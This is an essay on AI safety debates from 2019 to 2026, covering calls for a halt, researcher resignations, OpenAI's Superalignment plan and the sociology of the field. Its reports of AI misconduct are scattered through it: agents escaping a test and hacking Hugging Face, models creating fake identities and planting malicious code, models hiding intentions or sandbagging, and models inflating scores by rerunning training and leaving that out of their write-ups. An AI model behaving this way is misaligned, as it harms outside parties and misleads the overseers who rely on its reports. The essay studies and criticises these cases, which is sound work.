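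But better average behaviour is weak evidence about rare failures. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The models tried to create fake online identities and slip malicious code into an open-source project.

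These incidents partly support the optimists of 2019, who had expected AI to fail visibly before it could fail fatally, and developers to learn from the failures. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated, but by 28 August OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. MIRI's researchers had predicted something like this.

Others doubted that a halt would ever happen, whatever its merits. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, reported in September that President Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown, and a proposed US ban on superintelligence has not become law. Someone who gives a halt a 5% chance has good reason to prepare for the 95% chance that it doesn't happen. MIRI would answer that research will not save anyone without a halt, which returns to the original disagreement about how hard alignment is, a question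 politics cannot settle.

MIRI was also risking its credibility. One reader worried that if alignment seemed to go well for a few years, nobody would listen to MIRI's other warnings. Someone replying from MIRI's side accepted this risk, saying that people should trust MIRI less if alignment turns out to be easier than MIRI says.

### Research with more time

Many people wanted both research and delay. Delay helps if research is working but slow, because each extra year allows more progress. If research is hopeless, delay only postpones the disaster, which is partly why Yudkowsky and Soares wanted smarter humans to take over the research.

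In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. A copy of the list saved on 28 July by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, 533 of them from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. By September the petition had more than 1,300. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among the first names on the list, and he later said he favoured voluntary slowing and binding rules for all companies. Such a tool is a lot like MIRI's off switch, and people can want one without agreeing on when to use it.

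Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, thought that even keeping AI progress at its present speed could be a win, and he was optimistic that engineers could build the tools for this (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). He thought political will was missing, as was legal protection for companies, which might break competition law if they agreed to restrain themselves together. He was joining METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, because he did not expect the public to support restraint unless it could see what the companies were doing.

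### The dispute reaches the companies

Researchers had been leaving AI companies with public warnings for some time. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and wrote in his letter that "the world is in peril", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He did not say exactly why he was leaving.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in early September got far more attention, and his post about it had more than 115 million views within days. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

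Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. That makes it harder to believe he was advertising AI's power, as people who warn about AI are often suspected of doing. The journalist Ian Krietzberg made a better criticism in Fortune (2026), that Coxon had revealed no secret practices and no specific wrongdoing. Coxon's post was an argument about the whole enterprise, and most of it was familiar to readers of MIRI.

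It mattered more that senior colleagues agreed with him. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes a surge of public attention that grew when company chief executives themselves called for a slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI in 2020 and now led alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

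Hubinger's number is a personal judgement about future AI. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that he considered the risk from current models low, and worried about a superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. Surveys show that such estimates are unreliable. In 2022 the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something about as bad. When the question covered only disasters in which people lose control of AI, the typical answer was 10%, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Even a tenth of these estimates would still be a far higher risk than anyone accepts from a power station.

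### Should safety researchers leave?

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He admitted that he had once played down the danger to keep doing work he loved. He thought safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with preparing the next model for release. He rejected the usual excuse that China or a less careful company would get there first, since in his view none of them was prepared to build AI safely.

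Bengio also offered people another place to work. In 2025 he had founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He wrote that LawZero lacked "time, and people like you", so he was asking for both a slowdown and more full-time researchers outside the companies. Critics doubt that the design will work well enough, or arrive soon enough, to matter.

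He conceded that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders do, which is the best reason for staying. Hubinger and Marks could speak with authority about Anthropic's lack of a plan because they worked there. Benton described another common reason, that someone less conscientious would replace anyone who quit. Some people were still joining AI companies, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude.

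Whether leaving helps probably depends on the researcher's job. When someone like Coxon leaves, the company loses help with making models more powerful, so it may slow down a little. If it loses someone like Benton, who might have noticed a fault, it may carry on at the same speed with less protection. Such departures could still help if enough of these researchers left together to delay a model, or if they did more good outside. Bengio addressed his appeal to both kinds of researcher, but it is much more convincing for those who make models more powerful.

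Coxon thought many of his colleagues had resigned themselves to the race, so they stayed, kept quiet and tried to make their own part of it safe.

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion from investors when it sold shares to the public on November 19. The day before, the Center for AI Safety released a statement about the risks the company was taking. More than 1,000 people have now signed it.

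Anthropic now had more money to spend on the problem, but according to Nolan, Marks had written in September that researchers still had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. A company that doubts whether a model is safe to release could keep it for internal use, but that would not make the model safe. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a model used only internally may also help to build its successor.

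## 2022–2026: Plans to leave the research to AI systems

Some people who doubted both that researchers would finish in time and that governments would impose a halt still hoped that AI systems could do the research. In March 2022 Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The term comes from business, where it means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike thought people might never solve the whole control problem by themselves, but they might build an AI system that was good enough at alignment research, and trustworthy enough, to help align a more capable system, which could then help align the next.

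Such a system would not have to be cleverer than the best human researchers, because it could work faster and in many copies at once. It would not need access to the open internet either. Leike also thought it was often easier to recognise a good idea than to have one, so people could have a model generate a million ideas about alignment and look for the best. In his experience, the field had more promising projects than people to do them. If AI systems did the work, an organisation could turn money and computing power into research without first training anyone for ten years.

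Leike acknowledged that his plan might bring dangerous AI closer. Most experimental work on alignment looks much like other machine learning research, so a system that can speed up one can probably speed up the other. He argued that companies would very likely automate machine learning research anyway. If so, his plan would do little extra harm, but alignment could still fall behind.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

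On 5 July 2023 OpenAI adopted the idea. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, that would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI expected to align that first system in roughly this way:

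1. Train it with help from other AI systems, which assist people in judging work that is too hard for them to judge alone. Study whether what it learns on tasks people can judge carries over to tasks they cannot.
2. Search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the network.
3. Deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether these methods catch them.

In the third step, the researchers know the right answer because they planted the fault themselves. But they can only plant faults they have thought of.

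OpenAI conceded that its existing methods, including RLHF, would not work on systems much smarter than people. It said it would not count the problem as solved until it had convinced other machine learning and safety researchers with its evidence. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the plan was "pretty likely going to work".

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

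*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) is based on interviews with half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They all said the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The team had published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

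The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman was then reinstated. Sutskever never came back to work, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. All the sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their equity in the company, but their account agrees with what Leike said publicly.

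OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to concentrate more on testing the models they were developing than on theories about future ones.

The promise was also vague. According to one source, nobody told the team whether it would get its share evenly over the four years or mostly in the fourth. Even a company that kept such a promise might give less than it seems to. If its computing power doubles every year, a fifth of what it had in 2023 is a tenth of its total in 2024 and a fortieth in 2026.

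The team never got the resources, so its end is weak evidence about whether an AI system can do alignment research. It does show a risk in Leike's plan to replace scarce researchers with computing power, because a company also needs that computing power for its products, and its managers decide who gets it.

### Is research easier to judge than to do?

Joe Carlsmith gave the plan its most thorough defence in 2025, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He argued that a safe human-level AI researcher should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, and that building the researcher first would probably get people to a safe superintelligence sooner. This is a good reason to prefer Leike's route over building a superintelligence directly, though people might be unable to do either.

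Carlsmith thought a great deal depended on whether people could tell good alignment research from bad. If they can't, they may train a system to flatter them or cheat, or they may not know how to judge its work. He divided research by how people judge it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a score | See whether the number improved | Making a model cheat less often on tests |
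| Ordinary science | Run experiments and test predictions | Finding out how training changes a model's stated reasoning |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Deciding whether a safety plan has missed a serious danger |

Leike's claim is convincing for the first two kinds. Carlsmith cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers trained a model not to reveal bad intentions in its reasoning. The model hid the intentions and went on cheating. An AI system could argue persuasively for this training method, but an experiment would expose the problem.

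People have a much worse record of judging conceptual research. Philosophers and forecasters have long-running disagreements, and Carlsmith notes that alignment researchers disagree about which work in their own field is good. Open Philanthropy ran into this problem in 2016 when it tried to assess MIRI's papers. Despite such disagreements, a company that wants an AI system to match the best human experts must first decide who those experts are.

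In mathematics, by contrast, even an untrustworthy AI system can be very useful, because a computer can check its proofs. If a proof is written in a suitable formal language, the computer can check that every step follows from the ones before, whether the author was a professor, an honest AI system or a hostile one. Readers still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant, but that is usually far easier than finding the proof.

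No such checker exists for alignment. To use one, somebody would have to state formally what it means for a system never to cause a disaster, and describe the system and its surroundings accurately enough to prove that it never will. Karnofsky pointed out in 2012 that cryptographers sometimes get their definitions wrong even for a single security scheme. The hundreds of mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 are therefore weak evidence that similar models could solve alignment.

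AI systems might help people judge the harder work, by breaking it into smaller questions or by arguing opposite sides in front of a human. Carlsmith was unsure how far this would go, and doubted that people hired online for small tasks could assess new work in string theory, however many AI debates they listened to. But researchers can test such methods. They could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. For philosophy, they could plant subtle mistakes in arguments and see whether people can find them with AI help.

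Carlsmith therefore wanted to automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. He was cautiously optimistic that people could build the first automated researcher without a major conceptual advance.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues considered a plan in which AI agents gather evidence that each new generation of agents is safe, and take over the research once they outperform humans at all of it. They argued that the plan could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessment, even if none of the agents meant any harm, because so many of the tasks are hard to supervise.

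Mistakes that many agents share would make this worse. Suppose each of ten studies has a one-in-ten chance of missing some danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If copies of one model ran all ten and share a blind spot, the chance may be close to one in ten, and a reader would see ten studies that agree.

### An AI researcher that wants something else

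The problem is worse if the system is scheming, meaning secretly and strategically pursuing its own goal. Carlsmith compared this to reviewing an employee's code, where a review that catches honest mistakes may miss a fault the employee has carefully hidden. Scientists' methods of judging each other's work have mostly not had to deal with colleagues who want the whole field to fail. A scheming system might also do worse research than it could, and people might never learn what they had missed.

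Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming, and plausible that the first models able to do top-level alignment research would not be either. If they did scheme, developers might detect this and train it out. As a last resort, people could use scheming systems for work they could check very thoroughly, while blocking every way for the systems to escape or do damage. He found this idea frightening and thought anyone heading towards it should first look for a different plan. Using scheming systems would also work better for experiments than for conceptual research, where people most need help.

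His proposal is less extreme than the full handover that Redwood Research described in 2026, because human researchers could keep reading the work as it came out and step in when they saw a problem. That gives some protection, as long as they have time to read and can recognise a problem.

### Whether there is time

Carlsmith's main reason for automating alignment research was speed. If AI systems do most of the work of making AI more capable, while a small number of humans do the work of making it safe, the safety work will probably fall behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, discussed below, estimates that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability has been growing about 25-fold a year, because the supply of chips grows about 2.5-fold and the work each chip can do grows about tenfold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

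Faster AI does not speed up every part of the work equally, though. An invented example shows why the slowest part matters:

time needed = (years of work AI speeds up ÷ speed-up) + years of work it does not

Suppose human researchers would need 20 years to solve alignment, of which 16 are experiments and 4 are conceptual work. If AI makes the experiments 20 times faster but doesn't speed up the conceptual work, the whole job takes 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 years. Making the experiments 200 times faster only brings this down to about 4.1 years. Halving the time for the conceptual work instead would cut the 4.8 years to 2.8. If superintelligence were three years away, only that last improvement would finish the work in time.

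This is partly why Carlsmith still wanted companies to slow down. He thought it extremely dangerous to rush the research during an intelligence explosion, even with good automated researchers.

The plan also requires human specialists to train the AI systems that would replace them. Carlsmith pointed out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to train a model on and few experts to give feedback. The people who entered the field in the previous twenty years would have to provide the examples and the feedback. Putting off all alignment work in 2015 until AI could do it would have left the AI with less to learn from.

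### Problems that AI will solve too late

Even an aligned superintelligence might come too late for some problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, describes a scenario in which a century of technological progress happens within ten years. If the last century had gone ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, but people would not have thought any faster and elections would not have been held more often.

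Forethought gives two reasons for not leaving everything to later AI. First, some dangers, such as new weapons, may arrive before trustworthy superintelligence does. Second, some solutions, such as a promise to share power after advanced AI arrives, work only if people agree on them early. Countries all have some reason to make that promise while they do not know who will be ahead, but a country that has already won has much less. Reforming slow institutions also has to start early, because good advice from an AI will not make a parliament meet more often.

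By the same reasoning, people can leave a problem to later AI if it does little damage in the meantime and they will still be free to act on the answer. Many questions in medicine and engineering may qualify. Alignment qualifies only in part, because although later systems can help align their successors, somebody has to align the first system that does this work before anyone can rely on it.

### What AI researchers could do in 2026

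By 2026 there was evidence about how well AI systems do research, most of it about AI research in general. Some of the best evidence came from tests where researchers could measure success with a number. Those tests should be easier for the models than much of alignment research.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of training a model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

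On a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for its much slower training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the result. Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Both also overstated the originality of their methods.

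Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, did better but still did not match it, so the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. The test covers a single invention and compares the models with a published human success. Many human teams with the same chips would probably have failed too. The misleading write-ups matter more for Leike's plan. The testers could catch them by checking scores and training records, but there might be no such records for checking a misleading argument about whether a system is safe.

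*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested something closer to a researcher's whole job. Agents worked on two questions from unpublished research and did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases is a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge other answers harshly, but scientists normally rely on expert judgement to assess such work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on two case studies, makes the related point that most benchmarks cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, unlike much AI research.

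Epoch AI also tried the models on its own staff's regular work, including planning research projects and graphic design. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two averaged 65% in October. In November a newer Claude model averaged 82%, but Epoch AI found that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Even a model that scores 82% could make a critical mistake in safety research.

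The companies' own figures look more impressive. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on Epoch AI's scale of 0 to 5. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. At level 5, it needs no human involvement. Claude did not reach level 5 on any of the tasks.

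In February the share that Claude led had been under 1%. Some of this rise may come from the rating scale, because steady improvement looks sudden when many tasks pass from level 3 to level 4 at about the same time. The figure also measures who led the work, not how good it was. Claude's ratings of itself need an outside check.

A small team from METR spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

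METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take a good deal on trust. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. That date has a weak basis, since the doubling behind it might really be a 10% increase, but METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

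METR did not estimate whether alignment research had sped up as much. If it has not, Anthropic's researchers have less time for each new model than they had in 2025. People can also read only a small part of the AI's work. According to Anthropic, its monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and pass about 50 of them to a human.

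## 2022–2026: What studies and critics say about who joined and who was left out

Even if AI systems do most of the research, people have to judge it, and many of those able to judge it entered the field by a few similar routes. In 2022, social scientists began to study how that had happened.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton started by looking at the FTX Future Fund. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), covers web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce each other and hold several overlapping groups together as one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

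One paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates about AI on forums and chooses a career as a result. The student then builds language models at a technology company and reads papers on the same forums about making them safer. Most of the people this student meets have read the same things. Prizes and grants can add to this uniformity, because the donor usually picks both the question and the judges.

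Ahmed told the philosophy podcast *Overthink* (Episode 101) that many recruits had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. They posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it because the subject felt urgent.

Ahmed and her colleagues did not set out to compare AI safety with other communities, so their study cannot show that AI safety is unusual. Economists, for example, also read the same textbooks as one another and hire each other's students.

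### How much they agree

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 specialists on behalf of the research nonprofit FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models, and four expected something quite different. Seven found it at least somewhat convincing that the most likely disaster was a takeover by a misaligned AI, while two explicitly disagreed. They also disagreed about the field's mistakes. Some blamed it for encouraging a race by supporting the leading AI companies, and some thought it had been wrong to campaign for a pause.

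McLean concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might think, but had chosen interviewees partly for their range of opinions, which makes disagreement easier to find. Nobody from MIRI was available, and a commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* objected that most of the 17 interviewees worked for AI companies, Open Philanthropy or its close allies. All 17 already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews mostly show disagreement about how a disaster might happen and what to do about it.

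The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 people who attended an invitation-only summit in 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. When asked which fields most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of fourteen, while advocacy and policy ranked near the top. This is striking for a community that grew up around the case for paying researchers, though the respondents may have thought that technical research already got a fair share.

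One commenter guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organisers had also circulated memos about people using AI to seize power, and 73% of respondents wanted more work on that danger. The survey's author replied that attendees' own votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. On the whole, the respondents did not think the field was on track to solve alignment.

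*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that of 93 people working on AI safety or ethics, 47% were in North America and 44% in Europe, leaving about 9% elsewhere. Most came from one conference's attendance list, and 71% worked in universities, so the survey probably missed many people at companies and nonprofits.

### Did they believe it before they joined?

Suppose 1,000 students read *Superintelligence*, and the 100 who find it convincing go to work on AI safety. A survey of the field would then show that everyone in it is worried, although 900 of the readers were not. The result would be the same if the book were wrong, so agreement inside the field is very weak evidence for the belief that made people join.

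Any field has this problem to some extent. Few people become cancer specialists, for example, without believing that cancer is dangerous. But patients and their families can see the danger for themselves. To judge the danger of AI, it makes more sense to ask experts who did not choose safety as a career.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 9% of them safety researchers. Only a tenth of those invited replied. More than three quarters of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, and 42% thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about.

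Field also found that 63% knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would try to do many of the same things, such as avoid being switched off. The people least familiar with such ideas were the least worried. The arguments may persuade those who learn them, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read them.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants spent eight weeks reading and arguing with each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and raised their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median worried participant went from 25% to 20%. If the sceptics had merely been unaware of the arguments, or the worried group unaware of the objections, the two groups should have moved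 much closer together. But the organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, and less committed people might have moved more.

### Donors, friends and outsiders

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the most detailed case that a small circle decides which ideas get support. A few donors with ties to effective altruism pay for much of the training and nonprofit research. Researchers and grantmakers share offices in a few cities. They often share homes and have personal relationships too, as Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy's advisers did in 2017. Transformer gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

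Its main example is the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal numbers. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called this enthusiasm "misguided" and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Language researchers complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. Other critics compared studies of scheming AI to the ape language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language in apes were too quick to see it.

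Defenders usually say the field had little choice. Most academics dismissed the subject until recently, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which feels very long to someone who expects superintelligence within a few years. Peer review in machine learning is also often poor. This explains why a small group funded and judged its own work, but it doesn't show that the group chose well. The AI professor David Krueger often heard another reason for avoiding academic publishing: "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

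Open Philanthropy paid people to challenge its views. It received 135 entries for a contest on the subject, and gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run a tournament in which generalist forecasters were far less worried than specialists. That is more than most donors do. But critics who depend on the donor they are criticising may still hold back, and the institute was already due to receive $6.3 million from Open Philanthropy.

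The early preference for brilliant individual researchers discouraged other kinds of people. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the culture still rewards original research more than starting organisations or coordinating people. If so, the field overlooked some of the people it needed to put its research to use.

People from the social sciences and humanities were scarce too. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) closely read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that most never defined values and that many used a person's preference for one answer over another as a stand-in. They sampled papers citing four well-known works, all of which involve training models on preferences, so they were bound to find many that relied on preferences, but the sampling explains the missing definitions less well.

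### Tomorrow's disasters and today's harms

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Face recognition, for instance, has led police to arrest the wrong person. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) adds that companies can profit from talk of extinction, because such talk makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance.

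Huw Price, who helped found Cambridge's centre on existential risk, replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that people can care about both kinds of risk and that governments will have to regulate both. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that even if talk of extinction brings more investment in AI, critics still have to show that this investment distracts people from present harms.

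*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi that found no such distraction among individual readers. Stories about existential risk made them more worried about catastrophes without making them less worried about current harms. But a person can easily worry about both, while a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for wrongful arrests, and the experiment did not test for that kind of distraction.

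The effect on funding is also uncertain. Many effective altruists would otherwise have given their money to global health or pandemic prevention, so bias researchers may not have lost much funding.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted papers at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They found 2,874 that used only safety terms and 2,959 that used only ethics terms, so safety had not crowded out ethics at those conferences. They also found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one side, and that ethics researchers were nearly as insular as safety researchers. Still, half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both sides.

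### The charge of eugenics

Timnit Gebru, who studies AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more fundamental criticism in "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024). The paper appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Ahmed's, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The acronym covers seven movements, including transhumanism (improving humans with technology), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (giving great weight to the far future). Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build general AI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racist and ableist attitudes remain widespread in it. They also argue that its supporters talk about safety to avoid accountability.

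The field does have links to transhumanism. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both came from the Extropian circle, and Bostrom's racist email dates from that time. As Ahmed told Overthink, *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for particular traits. This doesn't show that most people now in the field share the attitudes Gebru and Torres describe, or that those who do are the ones worried about losing control of AI.

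In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan thinks the label helps outsiders see what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths, but both expect AI to transform the future. Brennan objects that Torres treats these beliefs as a package, when many effective altruists fear AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also thinks the dispute is mostly about facts, because someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within thirty years does not need an unusual theory of ethics to worry about it.

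Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety, instead of general AI. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research. MIRI wants to halt general AI too, so on whether to build it, these critics are closer to Yudkowsky than to the companies developing it.

### Hinton and Bengio

In March 2023 Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers. Later that month both signed a Center for AI Safety statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

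Neither had come to the subject through LessWrong or depended on effective altruist donors for a career. They had spent decades developing neural networks and had good reason to be proud of them. Their concern is therefore hard to dismiss as something they absorbed from a close circle of friends.

Ahmed regarded ChatGPT's release as a marketing stunt, and noticed that many people on the fringes of the community became worried after it. But ChatGPT also gave many people their first chance to see what these systems could do, and it is reasonable to change one's mind after seeing new evidence.

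Hinton and Bengio's reputations do not settle the question either. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who, according to Field, puts the risk at effectively zero.

Their support did make it easier for others to take the subject seriously. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that a speech to the European Parliament repeated the extinction warning, and that a year later Bengio became chair of one of the European Commission's working groups on rules for general-purpose AI. Krueger says academics had considered the subject "very fringe", but it became what the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra calls a "super, super hot topic" in universities.

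Chinese scientists had also joined, including Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who both signed the May statement. Surveys that recruit through Western conferences and summits reach few people like them, and so are a poor guide to the field outside North America and Europe.

### Where an idea comes from, and whether it is true

The community's origins explain much of what it studied. Mathematicians and programmers who had read Yudkowsky began with decision theory and a single superintelligent agent, where sociologists would probably have begun with something else, and they paid less attention to companies, elections or what people mean by values.

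Some speakers in *Why They Disagree* (2025) attribute the fear of AI to science fiction or to men's anxiety about losing status. Even if both explanations were true of everyone who worries about AI, AI could still be dangerous. Szilárd, for example, had read about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells before he thought of the chain reaction that made real ones possible.

Origins matter more when outsiders have to take the community's word for something. Sceptics can repeat an experiment that shows a model cheating, but nobody can check a 25% chance of disaster this way, so it matters whether the people who give that figure reached it independently or learned it from each other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that researchers publish their materials and the results of attempts to break their own work, so that outsiders can challenge their claims.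 This would help a great deal with experiments but much less with forecasts.

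## 2022–2026: How many people work on AI safety, and who pays them

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI safety, so every published total depends on which organisations the person counting had heard of. Stephen McAleese, who made the most detailed attempt, estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025. A full-time equivalent is one person's full-time work, or the same amount shared among several people. Around 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and the other 500 worked on things like policy, advocacy and forecasting.

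### What the counts miss

McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety. He fitted a curve to the number of people doing technical safety work since 2010 and got growth of 21% a year. At that rate, the number doubles about every 3.6 years.

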